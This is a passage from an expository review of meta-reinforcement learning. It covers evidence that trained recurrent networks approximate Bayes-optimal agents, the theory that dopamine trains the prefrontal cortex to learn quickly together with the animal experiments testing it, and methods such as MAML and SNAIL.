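Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the account by comparing trained LSTMs with optimal agents that they could specify exactly or almost exactly. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long. In the prediction tasks, the network predicted draws from a coin, a three-sided die, or a normal or exponential distribution, each with unknown parameters. On the bandits, the optimal agent used Gittins indices.

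The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and on the bandits the trained and optimal agents had essentially the same regret. Ten training runs with different starting weights took different paths early on, but all ended close to the optimal behaviour. The networks also continued to play well for 30 steps, although they had trained on only 20.

Two agents can behave alike and still work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. One machine *simulates* another if every state of the second has a matching state in the first, where matching states produce the same outputs and lead to matching states when given the same input. Two machines that can simulate each other run the same computation in this sense.

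In the test, both agents receive the same history, such as the same pulls and rewards. The experimenters record the optimal agent's state (two to four numbers) and the LSTM's state (64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits). They compress the LSTM's state to the same size as the optimal agent's by keeping the directions in which it varies most. A small separate network learns to translate one agent's states into the other's. The *state dissimilarity* is the average error of this translation on new histories. For the *output dissimilarity*, the experimenters place the translated state in the other agent and check whether that agent then acts as the original did. They run the procedure in both directions.

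The optimal agent simulated the LSTM very well, with low dissimilarity on both measures. In the other direction, the LSTM often produced noticeably different outputs when the experimenters gave it a state translated from the optimal agent.

Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network's summary of the past is sufficient but not minimal. After heads-tails-heads and after tails-heads-heads, the optimal agent is in the same state, two heads and one tail, but the LSTM may be in two slightly different states. Both LSTM states can be translated into the one optimal state, but an exact translation in the other direction is impossible because one state would have to become two. Training doesn't penalize the network for keeping this useless distinction. The procedure may also have added to the error, because when the experimenters placed a state in the LSTM, they set only the few main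 directions and fixed all the others at their average. In some tasks, those others carried about a tenth of the variation.

A low state dissimilarity is weak evidence on its own, because some untrained networks had one too. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a *reservoir effect*. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to produce a different pattern of activations for each history, so a translator can learn to read the counts from that pattern even though the network doesn't use them. The better evidence for the Bayesian account is that when the trained network's states are translated into the optimal agent's states, the optimal agent also produces similar outputs.

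### What else the memory holds

Later work confirmed that the extra content is there. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues repeated the simulation test on RL² agents with six kinds of tasks. In one, the Tiger problem, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure (reward 10) and the other a tiger (reward −100). It can first listen for a noisy clue, which gives a reward of −1. In other tasks, the hidden state changed during play. The agents came close to the optimal reward on most tasks, but the state of the recurrent layer was never equivalent to the minimal Bayesian summary.

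*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) finds the same in 60 LSTMs and GRUs of different sizes, trained on the movements of simulated walkers on a grid. The networks' activations contained the sufficient statistic along with additional variation.

Kuo and colleagues found signs that the surplus sometimes coincides with worse play. They compared RL² with a version in which a recurrent network learns to predict the next observation and reward, then passes a compressed summary to a second network that chooses the action. Only the second network is trained to maximize reward. The compressed summary came much closer to the Bayesian one than RL²'s did, even on tasks where both agents scored equally well.

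The scores also differed on two tasks. One was the hardest Tiger problem, in which the clues were unreliable and the tiger moved. The other resembled Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, in which an arm with a low reward reveals which arm is best. RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not use the information consistently, whereas the agent with the prediction objective performed optimally. Wang and colleagues' agents had solved their version, which Kuo and colleagues consider easier because its feedback had more structure.

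The prediction objective also helped when conditions changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on a moving tiger with clues that were right 70% of the time, then tested them with clues that were right 80% of the time. RL² averaged −25.6, while the agent with the prediction objective averaged −15.9, which was close to optimal. A likely reason is that reward trains a network to make only the distinctions that change its choices, while prediction also trains it to track the hidden state when its current choice would be the same either way.

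### Learning curves

The Bayesian account also has consequences for the order in which a network learns the parts of a new task. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compared ordinary networks, which learned one task by changing their weights, with LSTMs trained on many such tasks, which learned a new one in their activations. The LSTMs needed roughly a thousand times fewer examples on the simplest task, but Rabinowitz focused instead on what each system learned early and late.

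In that task, the system had to learn a linear function from two numbers to two numbers. Such a function stretches its input more in some directions than others, and ordinary networks learn the strongly stretched directions first. When Rabinowitz made the stretch along a direction 50 times weaker, an ordinary network took about 9 times as long to learn it, but the LSTM took only 1.05 times as long.

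Another task used curves made of five sine waves of different frequencies. Ordinary networks needed 6.4 times as many steps for the fastest wave as for the slowest, and the LSTM needed 1.5 times as many.

The largest gap appeared in a bandit with five situations and five actions. In each situation, one action gave a reward 80% of the time and the others 20%. An ordinary RL agent took about 400 times as long to learn the last situation as the first. As it got better at one situation, it began to favour the same action everywhere, so it stopped trying the actions that other situations required. The LSTM, which had learned in training that the situations were unrelated, took 4.3 times as long, close to the 3.9 that Rabinowitz measured when a separate LSTM handled each situation.

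The LSTM architecture does not explain the difference in the regression tasks, because an LSTM trained on a single linear function learned the strong directions first, as ordinary networks do. Bayesian inference learned all the parts of both regression problems at about the same time, as the meta-trained LSTMs did. This match is only weak evidence that the LSTMs perform Bayesian inference, because ordinary least squares would also recover all the directions of a nearly noiseless linear function from a handful of examples.

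The LSTMs behaved differently while the outer loop was still running. Early in training, they could learn the slow waves but not the fast ones, and the situations in the bandit interfered with each other. On the linear task, they learned the weak directions better than the strong ones, the reverse of what an ordinary network does. Mikulik and colleagues also found that some parts of the lifetime approached optimal play before others. A network that isn't fully trained may therefore have learned some parts of the Bayesian solution much better than others.

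### When the argument applies

The Bayesian argument describes the best possible network for a task distribution. A trained network may fall short because its architecture can't represent the optimal solution, because training doesn't find it, or because the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

Mikulik and colleagues tested how much memory matters by replacing the LSTM with networks that received only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. A window as long as the whole lifetime restored almost all of the lost performance on some tasks, but on others the scores levelled off below the LSTM's. How much a network must remember also depends on the task. On a simple bandit, the order of wins and losses does not matter, so many histories can share one summary. Ortega and colleagues note that without such regularities, the number of cases a network must distinguish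 grows exponentially with the length of the lifetime.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares different kinds of networks on prediction tasks with a known exact answer. It measures error as the average gap, in bits, between the network's uncertainty and the correct uncertainty.

| Network | Ruling out possibilities (error) | Tracking a changing hidden state (error) | Recalling a stored pair (correct) |
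|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |

In the first task, the network learned a secret one-to-one code between 20 symbols and could rule out every answer it had already seen. The LSTM did this almost perfectly. It failed on a task in which a hidden state jumped at random between five values, with new probabilities in every sequence. There it had about the same error as a network with neither recurrence nor attention. It also failed to recall which of 16 cues went with which target. Mamba is a newer recurrent design, a *selective state-space model*, in which the current input controls how the memory changes. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) proves that training on many tasks drives networks of this type towards Bayes-optimal prediction in the limit.

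Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can add up evidence about something fixed but cannot follow something that changes. This seems too broad. Wang's LSTMs adapted well to a bandit whose good arm switched, and Kuo's RL² agents came close to the optimum on bandits with changing arms. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), LSTMs, GRUs and even plain recurrent networks learned to track the hidden states of four random processes, and a simple linear map could recover the correct probabilities from their activations. The rules of change probably make the difference. In these cases they stayed the same throughout training, so the weights could store them. Agarwal's LSTM had to read new rules at the start of every sequence and then apply them, which is a much harder use of a fixed-size memory. (Researchers have since recovered similar probabilities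 from the activations of ordinary language models, as in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026).)

The clear results also come from tasks with a known optimal solution, which researchers need for comparison with the network's behavior. Mikulik and colleagues see the method's main promise in tasks for which nobody has a workable exact solution, but they leave open what kind of imperfect solution training produces there.

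Some recent theory relaxes the idealized assumptions. *Learning to Infer* (2026) considers networks that learn to choose among a fixed set of statistical models, and proves that a finite number of training tasks is enough for an error that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The required number of tasks grows more slowly than n. The theorem still assumes that training gets close to the best available weights. If none of the models is correct, the error bound also depends on how far they are from the truth.

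Even a perfect Bayesian can do badly outside the training distribution, because its starting beliefs are wrong. Rabinowitz trained LSTMs on curves that contained only the three fastest of the five waves, and they later failed to fit the other two at all. A Bayesian who considered those waves impossible would fail in the same way. But on his linear task, the LSTMs failed where a Bayesian would not. They increasingly underestimated functions that stretched their input more than about 95% of the training examples did. Such functions were rare in training but not impossible, and the examples contained hardly any noise, so Bayesian inference would have learned them almost exactly. On this task, the LSTMs therefore matched Bayesian inference for common functions but not for rare ones.

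A network can learn to learn even if no trainer deliberately supplies the tasks. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network with a finite memory, learning from a single endless stream of data, must return to some memory state repeatedly. Each stretch between two returns is like a lifetime, because the memory starts in the same state while the source of the data may be in a different one, which serves as the task. Updating the network's weights on long stretches of such a stream can therefore produce meta-learning that nobody planned, which Ortega and colleagues call spontaneous meta-learning. They warn that it is hard to control what the network learns this way and regard this as an open problem for AI safety.

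## Does the prefrontal cortex learn in the same way?

A brain also keeps a memory while it learns from one long stream of experience, so unplanned meta-learning could happen there too. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues, largely the same DeepMind group that had built the 2016 agents, based a theory of the brain on those agents. They proposed that the chemical messenger dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, until activity in this region can carry out a faster learning procedure of its own.

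### Dopamine as an error signal

In the standard model of reward learning, brief rises and dips in dopamine carry an error like the r − V of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The usual formula also counts what the animal now expects to come next:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ.

Once an animal has learned that a light always comes shortly before a drop of juice, the light, which still arrives unexpectedly, sets off a burst of dopamine. The juice itself causes little response, but if it fails to come, dopamine dips below its normal level. According to the standard model, these prediction errors change the strength of the connections between neurons (synapses) in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely.

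This kind of learning is *model-free*, because the animal stores only how much reward each action has brought. A *model-based* learner also knows what each action leads to, and can work out an action's value from its likely consequences.

By 2018 some findings did not fit the standard model well. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex encoded recent choices and rewards and seemed to turn them into values and then into new choices, which amounts to a complete RL algorithm running in neural activity. This suggested that the brain had two RL systems, and it was unclear why. One proposal was that dopamine handled model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex handled model-based learning. But dopamine signals also reflected knowledge of how a task worked, which a purely model-free system should not have.

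### Three premises and a consequence

The theory starts from three premises, none of them new. First, the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the striatum and thalamus connected to it form a recurrent network. This network receives information about what the animal sees, what it just did and what reward it got, and it produces actions and estimates of value. Second, dopamine adjusts the network's synapses by model-free RL. Third, animals face a series of related tasks.

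Wang and colleagues' new claim was that these three conditions together are enough to produce meta-RL. Synapses correspond to weights, and dopamine drives the outer loop that changes them. The inner loop runs in prefrontal activity and can learn a new task before the synapses have changed much. On this view, the dopamine-based RL system builds the prefrontal one, rather than competing with it or duplicating it.

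To support the claim, Wang and colleagues trained networks on versions of six experiments from neuroscience and psychology. The networks and the outer loop were much the same as in 2016, and the researchers again froze the weights before every test.

### Values, volatility and inferred rewards

The first simulation copied experiments in which monkeys chose between two targets on a screen to earn juice. A target became more likely to pay the longer the monkey left it alone. In the simulated version, a target with a baseline chance p₀ that has gone n trials without a visit pays with probability

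1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹.

If one target has a baseline reward probability of 0.4 and the other 0.1, the poorer target's probability rises to 0.41 after four trials without a visit, making it briefly the better choice. A good strategy is to divide choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each target yields, and the monkeys did this. Neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, encoded the previous choice, the previous reward, the current values of the targets and the coming choice.

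After about 15,000 training lifetimes, the network divided its choices in much the same way, even for baselines it had not seen in training. Its units carried the same variables as the monkeys' neurons. The comparison is loose because the monkey data show the share of neurons that carry each variable, while the network data show the average strength of the units' correlation with each variable.

The second simulation was about the speed of learning. In a study by Behrens and others, people played a two-armed bandit that was stable for a while and then changed often. They learned faster in the changeable periods, as they should. Activity in the dorsal cingulate cortex, which Wang and colleagues count as part of the prefrontal cortex, tracked how changeable the bandit was.

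The 2016 agents had already adjusted their learning speed on a similar bandit. The new simulation added an analysis of the network's units, about 37% of which tracked volatility. The learning rates that best described the network's choices were orders of magnitude larger than 0.00005, the rate at which the outer loop changed the weights. The two rates measure different things, because the first is a fraction of a reward error and the second scales a small change to every weight. But the gap illustrates how an inner algorithm can adapt within a few trials while the outer loop needs thousands of lifetimes.

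The third simulation addressed the puzzle about dopamine. Bromberg-Martin and others had shown monkeys a target on either the left or the right. Only one of the two targets led to juice, and from time to time they swapped roles. Once a monkey had found that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the *other* target the next time it appeared, although the monkey had not yet experienced that target's new value. A learner that updates only the value of what it has just tried could not do this.

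The network's prediction errors showed the same effect. This follows from the design, because the error δ includes the value estimates V, which come from the recurrent network. Once the network has learned in training that the targets swap roles, its value estimates reflect the swap, and so do the errors. In the monkeys, however, the dopamine response was weaker when the change was inferred than when it was experienced, and the model did not reproduce this difference. Recordings from the lateral habenula, a region that influences dopamine neurons, resembled the model more closely.

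### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and others designed the two-step task in 2011 to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues used in 2018, each trial starts with a choice between actions A1 and A2. A1 leads to state S1 80% of the time and to S2 otherwise, and A2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial.

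Suppose the player chooses A1, lands in S2 by the uncommon route and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits the action it took and becomes more likely to choose A1 again. A model-based learner concludes that S2 is the good state and switches to A2, which usually leads there. If S2 is indeed the good state, A2 pays with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and A1 with probability 0.26. The two kinds of learner therefore tend to respond differently after an uncommon transition:

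| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stay | Stay |
| Uncommon transition, reward | Stay | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Uncommon transition, no reward | Switch | Stay |

People and rats typically show at least some of the model-based pattern. In 2016, Wang and colleagues found that their agent showed it perfectly on an easier version of the task, with 75% common transitions and a good state that stayed the same for a whole lifetime of ten trials. The 2018 network did the same on the harder version. Its prediction errors also closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89), and the part of the model-free errors that differed from the model-based ones explained essentially none of the variation in the network's errors. Daw's human subjects seemed to use both kinds of learning, so the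 network was more purely model-based than they were.

This result was striking because the outer loop was model-free. It suggests that the brain would not need a separate system to train model-based behaviour, since dopamine could produce it by training the prefrontal network.

However, the stay-or-switch pattern does not prove that a learner plans. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe two strategies that produce it without considering where an action might lead. One uses fixed rules that link the last trial to the next choice, such as "after a reward in S1, choose A1". The other keeps an estimate of which state is currently the good one and has a fixed action for each possibility. Both work as long as the links between actions and states do not change, and both earn more reward than simple model-free learning.

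Akam and colleagues also found that a simplified version of the task can make a model-free learner look model-based. A player that already favours the better action tends to see more rewards after common transitions, and also tends to repeat that action regardless of what it learned from the last trial. Adding a term to the statistical analysis corrects for this. The original task has a different weakness, in that planning barely improves performance. In simulations of the original task, the model-based player won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free player on 55.8%. On the simplified version, they won on 64.9% and 59.4%.

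Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that other interpretations were possible. In 2018 they looked at the influence of several past trials, which ruled out one model-free explanation. But the second of Akam's strategies remains a good candidate. The links between actions and states never changed during training, which lasted a million trials, so the weights could have stored the right action for each answer. The comparison of prediction errors doesn't settle the matter either, because the model-based algorithm that Wang and colleagues used as their standard also kept a running estimate of which state was good. The network clearly used the structure of the task, but these results don't show that it worked out consequences before it acted. (AI safety researchers debated a related question about this paper in 2020, namely whether such a network is itself an optimizer.)

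A better test swaps the common and uncommon transitions from time to time. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) introduced such swaps to break the fixed link between where rewards appear and the best first action, so that a player who relies on that link does worse than one who plans.

### Harlow's monkeys

The fifth simulation was based on the experiment that gave "learning to learn" its name. In 1949 Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one covering a well with food and the other covering an empty well. The monkey picked one, and then Harlow shuffled their positions and offered the choice again. The food stayed with the same object for six trials, and then two new objects replaced them.

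At first the monkeys needed several trials to settle on the right object in each set. After a few hundred sets they needed only one trial. Their first choice was still a guess, since they couldn't tell whether a new object hid food. They then stayed with that object if it did and otherwise switched to the other, which they had never seen rewarded. The monkeys had learned that exactly one object in each set hid food and that its position didn't matter.

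In the simulated version, the network received an 84-by-84-pixel image of a virtual screen. It had to look at a cross in the centre, wait for two photographs to appear and turn its view towards one of them. The right photograph earned a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. The test used 1,000 photographs that had not appeared in training. Successful networks chose at random on the first trial and almost perfectly from the second. They did equally well on a variant in which the wrong photograph was new on every trial, so they had not simply learned to recognise a familiar pair.

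Only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curves include only those. In the 2016 version, which had lifetimes of up to ten trials, training also failed more often than not, succeeding in 26% of runs with a single LSTM and 43% with two stacked LSTMs. The successful networks of 2018 also needed far more practice than the monkeys. Even after they started to beat chance, they took a median of 4,875 further lifetimes to master the task, and the slowest took 82,760. The simulation therefore reproduces the result of Harlow's training but not its speed. Like the human players of Frostbite, the monkeys had earlier experience.

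### Blocking and triggering dopamine

The last simulation gave dopamine a second role. In an experiment by Stopper and others, rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and a risky one that sometimes gave a large reward. When the experimenters blocked dopamine as the risky lever gave a reward, the rats chose that lever less often. When they triggered dopamine as the risky lever gave none, the rats chose it more often. The usual explanation is that the false error signal changed the rats' synapses.

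Wang and colleagues reproduced these effects in a network whose weights were fixed. They fed the prediction error into the network in place of the reward, then artificially raised or lowered it on certain trials. The network shifted its choices in the same directions as the rats, because it processed the altered signal as information about how much reward the lever had given. In the brain, dopamine might likewise both train the prefrontal network and supply it with information about recent rewards. The theory doesn't require dopamine to play this second role, though. The network needs some information about reward, but the taste of juice could provide it.

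### How much the simulations prove

The simulations show that the theory can account for a wide range of findings with one simple mechanism. Wang and colleagues did not tune the networks to fit the data, but they aimed only to match the qualitative pattern of the results, which is an easier test to pass. They chose all six experiments after the results were known, as examples of what the theory could explain.

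The model leaves out most of the brain's anatomy. One fully connected LSTM represents the whole prefrontal cortex and the structures attached to it, although the original findings came from parts with different functions. The training procedure, which sends error signals backwards through the network over up to 300 steps, has no agreed counterpart in the brain. Each network was also trained only on variants of a single laboratory task, a much narrower range of experience than an animal has.

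A more basic limitation is that the researchers froze the network's weights. In DeepMind's summary, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) treat the network's success with frozen weights as support for a larger role for dopamine. But a network with frozen weights can learn only through its activity, so its success shows that this kind of learning is possible. An animal's synapses can change at any time, and fast changes in them could produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't separate the two explanations. An experimenter has to block synaptic change in a living animal and see which kind of learning suffers.

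### Separating plasticity from activity

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this in mice, focusing on the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. Thirsty mice licked a spout on the left or the right for water. One side was more likely to give water, and the better side switched every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a side. In the theory's terms, the improvement from session to session is the outer loop, and the adjustment from trial to trial is the inner loop.

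The researchers gave some mice a protein that blocks the enzyme CaMKII when exposed to blue light. Blocking CaMKII prevents the usual lasting strengthening of synapses but leaves already strong synapses unchanged. In 30 daily sessions, the researchers shone the light on the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice. The five treated mice did as well as the five control mice for the first five days, but then fell behind and were slower to learn to use past rewards.

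The same treatment had no detectable effect on five mice that had already mastered the task. They continued to adjust their choices from trial to trial while the light was on. So synaptic plasticity in this region was necessary for mice to improve efficiently across sessions, but apparently not for the fast learning within a session that they had acquired by then.

A third experiment silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in trained mice before about 13% of their choices. On those trials, past rewards largely stopped influencing their choices, and the mice reverted to a habitual preference for one side. Together, the three results fit the theory well and are the strongest direct evidence for it.

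After a trial in which the orbitofrontal cortex was silenced, the influence of past rewards largely returned on the next trial. If ongoing activity there were the only record of those rewards, silencing should have erased it. Another region probably holds a copy, and Hattori and colleagues expect other areas to help maintain and update values. They also can't exclude plasticity that doesn't depend on CaMKII. And since they did not interfere with dopamine, the experiment doesn't show what trains the orbitofrontal cortex.

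The same split between plasticity and activity appears outside the prefrontal cortex. In *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) studied the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what is good or dangerous. Mice smelled two odours, one of which was followed by water. For some mice the pairing never changed, and for others the odours swapped roles in every session.

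The mice learned much faster after repeated swaps. The time constant fell from 80.5 trials to 2.4 for learning that an odour now brought water, and from 52.3 to 8.1 for learning that it no longer did. A drug that blocks CaMKII in the amygdala impaired the initial learning of a fixed odour, but did not impair fast updating in mice that had practised swaps. Silencing the amygdala impaired both groups.

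The fast learning produced short-lived memories. Mice with fixed odours still knew them after eight days without practice, but mice with swapping odours had forgotten the current arrangement by the next day, and even a five-minute pause within a session was enough to bring them to chance. This is expected if the memory is held in ongoing activity. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in recurrent networks whose weights they never froze. The networks first learned through their weights and then, after repeated swaps, abruptly changed to learning through their activations. The inner loop can therefore take over even when the weights remain free to change, so the theory need not assume an artificial freeze.

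These results support the general mechanism more than the claim about where it occurs. Wang and colleagues suggested that meta-RL might arise only in the loop through the prefrontal cortex, because other loops may lack information about recent actions and rewards or may not hold it long enough. They did not rule out other sites, and meta-RL now seems to occur in the amygdala too.

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex also show its activity changing as animals learn how to learn. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, trained four rats in a maze with three patches of reward. If a rat stayed in one patch, the chance of a reward fell by 80% on the next visit to the same spot and recovered only when the rat went elsewhere. Over days of practice, the rats learned to leave the best patch briefly and then come back, even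 when the poorer patch had just given a reward.

Early in training, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex moved in opposite directions after a reward and after a failure. Late in training, it moved towards the pattern for leaving the patch after either outcome, as the depletion rule requires. Individual neurons encoded value about as strongly as before, so the change was in how the population's activity evolved. In *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning* (2026), monkeys at first adapted slowly when the better-rewarded direction changed, but after training they switched after a single unexpected outcome. The theory predicts recordings like these, but they can't show that the changes in activity cause the faster learning or that dopamine produced those changes.

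### Hidden states and the hippocampus

Many neuroscientists describe the same behaviour as *latent-state inference*. An animal that knows two options swap roles only has to work out which arrangement currently holds, which is the hidden, or latent, state. One surprising outcome can then change the value of both options. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018) found that dopamine responses in mice fit prediction errors computed from such inferences. In *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed*, Devitt reports on an experiment by Christine Constantinople and others in which trained rats could no longer infer hidden states when the researchers disrupted the orbitofrontal cortex.

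This account and meta-RL can both be true. Ortega and colleagues argued that a fully trained meta-RL agent should act as if it inferred the task from its observations, so latent-state inference may describe what the inner loop does. Latent-state inference does not explain how an animal comes to know which hidden states exist, and meta-RL is one possible explanation.

Evidence about the hippocampus, a region essential for memories of places and events, challenges the emphasis on the prefrontal cortex more strongly. According to *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024), mice need the lower part of the hippocampus to infer hidden states in a two-armed bandit, and dopamine in the striatum reflects the inference. In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2022), mice got better at new problems with the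 same structure but different layouts, and the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex represented the problems in complementary ways.

The hippocampus might also make up for a weakness of the inner loop, which relies on ongoing activity that fades, as it did in Lee's mice. An animal that returns to a familiar problem would benefit from recalling what it found last time. Wang and colleagues left open how meta-RL would interact with this kind of episodic memory. Their LSTM had no separate store for past events, so the simulations can't show how the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus divide the work.

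### What trains the network?

In the most serious rival account, fast learning happens in prefrontal activity, but dopamine does not train it. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained mice on a two-step task with 80% common transitions. They measured dopamine and found that it reflected inferred value. After a reward at the upper port, the dopamine response to the lower port on the next trial was weaker, as though the mice knew that only one port could be good at a time. This agrees with Wang's third and fourth simulations.

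The researchers then used light to activate dopamine neurons on a quarter of the trials. Activating them just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice, but doing so at the moment of reward or failure did not change the next choice, although natural rewards strongly affected it. The data were about 20 times more likely if the stimulation at that moment had no effect than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons at the same moment made no difference either.

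This result counts against the standard model as an explanation of trial-by-trial choices, so it supports the case for an inner loop. But it also counts against the second role that Wang and colleagues proposed for dopamine. If the prefrontal network learned about rewards from dopamine, false bursts at the outcome should have misled it, as they did in the sixth simulation. In this task the mice must have detected rewards some other way, perhaps from the water itself or the sound that announced it.

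The behavior of Stopper's rats may have a simpler explanation. They pressed a lever and got the outcome directly, so a false burst would reinforce the press they had just made. In the two-step task, the last action before the outcome was a poke at the upper or lower port, and reinforcing that poke would not favor going left or right on the next trial.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a two-part model to explain their data. A recurrent network represents the prefrontal cortex and learns only to predict what it will observe next. A second, non-recurrent network represents the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, and learns values and actions from dopamine errors. With all weights fixed, the model tracked the good port in its recurrent activity and changed its choices from trial to trial. It also reproduced the effects of stimulation. It reproduced the mice's tendency to learn much more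 from rewards than from failures only after the researchers changed the network's input.

The division between predicting and choosing resembles the design of the agent with a prediction objective that Kuo and colleagues tested. Prediction gives a brain much more to learn from, because every observation provides an error signal while rewards are rare. But a network trained on reward has a narrower focus, which could help in a world full of irrelevant detail. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extends the original model to networks that learn which computations are worth the resources they use.

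Wang and colleagues proposed testing their theory by disrupting dopamine signals during initial training, which should prevent model-based behaviour from developing if dopamine trains the prefrontal network. Hattori's and Blanco-Pozo's groups did not run this test. The first blocked plasticity but left dopamine alone, and the second manipulated dopamine only in mice that already knew the task. The experimenters would also have to record from the prefrontal cortex, because in both models an animal without dopamine signals would fail to learn which actions to take. If prefrontal activity came to track the hidden state even without normal dopamine signals, it would be more likely that the network is trained by prediction. Otherwise, the case for meta-RL would be much stronger.

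## How far did the method get beyond small tasks?

From 2017 on, AI researchers tried to extend meta-RL beyond bandits, small mazes and single laboratory tasks. Their agents did well when tasks differed in a few known ways, but mostly did badly when they faced a new kind of task or had to discover complicated hidden rules.

### Learning by changing the weights

The main rival to memory-based meta-RL was MAML. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept the outer loop but left the inner learning to ordinary gradient descent. To adapt to task i, the agent plays some episodes with its starting weights θ and then takes a step

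θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where α is the step size and Lᵢ is the loss on that task, which in RL is the negative of the expected reward. The outer loop looks for the θ that minimizes

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)).

This sum scores the weights after the step, so θ itself need not be good at any task. If half the tasks reward a simulated robot for running forwards and half for running backwards, ordinary training on the mixture has to compromise between them, but MAML searches for weights that can adapt to either with a little experience. In such running tasks, MAML adapted within two or three gradient steps, while ordinary pretraining sometimes gave a worse start than random weights.

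But every gradient step needs fresh experience. Finn and colleagues used 20 or 40 episodes of 200 time steps, so a single update took 4,000 or 8,000 time steps. On the same tasks, Mishra and colleagues found that networks with memory identified the required speed or direction almost at once, within the first episode. These tasks differ in only one number, which an agent can infer from a few rewards. A learned procedure can exploit this, but gradient descent applies the same general update rule to every task.

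MAML also did poorly when exploration mattered. On bandit problems with ten arms and 100 pulls, it earned 70.1 coins, against 83.5 for RL², and Mishra and colleagues found that training it at 500 pulls took too much computation. Its advantage is that it can keep learning. Finn and colleagues trained it to perform well after one gradient step, but it kept improving with more steps. A network with frozen weights has no other way to adapt when its learned procedure does not suit the task.

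### From a recurrent state to attention

Mishra's group kept the fast learning in the activations but changed the agent's memory. In a recurrent network, a result from step 3 can influence step 400 only if it survives 397 updates of a fixed-size state, so the network has to select what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need. Their design, SNAIL (Simple Neural Attentive Learner), keeps a record of every step and selects what to look up later.

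The lookup uses *attention*, in the form that the transformer had introduced the same year. The network computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for every step j so far, and a query q for the current step. It then reads out

Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the keys and the weights wⱼ add up to one. Steps whose keys match the query count most. On a bandit, for example, a query could pick out the earlier pulls of one particular arm.

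Attention of this kind ignores the order of the steps, but order matters when an action leads to a reward. SNAIL therefore alternates attention with *temporal convolutions*, layers that combine each step with earlier ones at fixed distances. The distance doubles from layer to layer, so nine layers can cover 500 steps. When Mishra and colleagues removed either component in an image-labelling test, accuracy fell. Convolutions alone did about as well as the full network with one example per category, but they did worse with five, even though the sequence was only 26 steps long.

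SNAIL improved on RL² in the small random worlds, as well as on very long bandits and in large mazes. With 100 episodes in the small worlds, it collected 94.1% of what a player with full knowledge could get, compared with 92.2% for RL² and 95.1% for the best hand-designed algorithm. Mishra and colleagues also expected the design to do well at language modelling, where transformers later became standard.

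### Learning to run experiments

A better memory does not by itself make the learned procedure more sophisticated. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues asked whether the outer loop could produce an inner algorithm that distinguishes causes from correlations.

People who exercise more may be healthier partly because they are younger. With E for exercise, H for health and A for age, the health one should expect in somebody who happens to exercise an amount e is

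p(H | E = e) = Σ_A p(H | e, A) p(A | e).

Making somebody exercise does not change their age, so the effect of an intervention is

p(H | do(E = e)) = Σ_A p(H | e, A) p(A).

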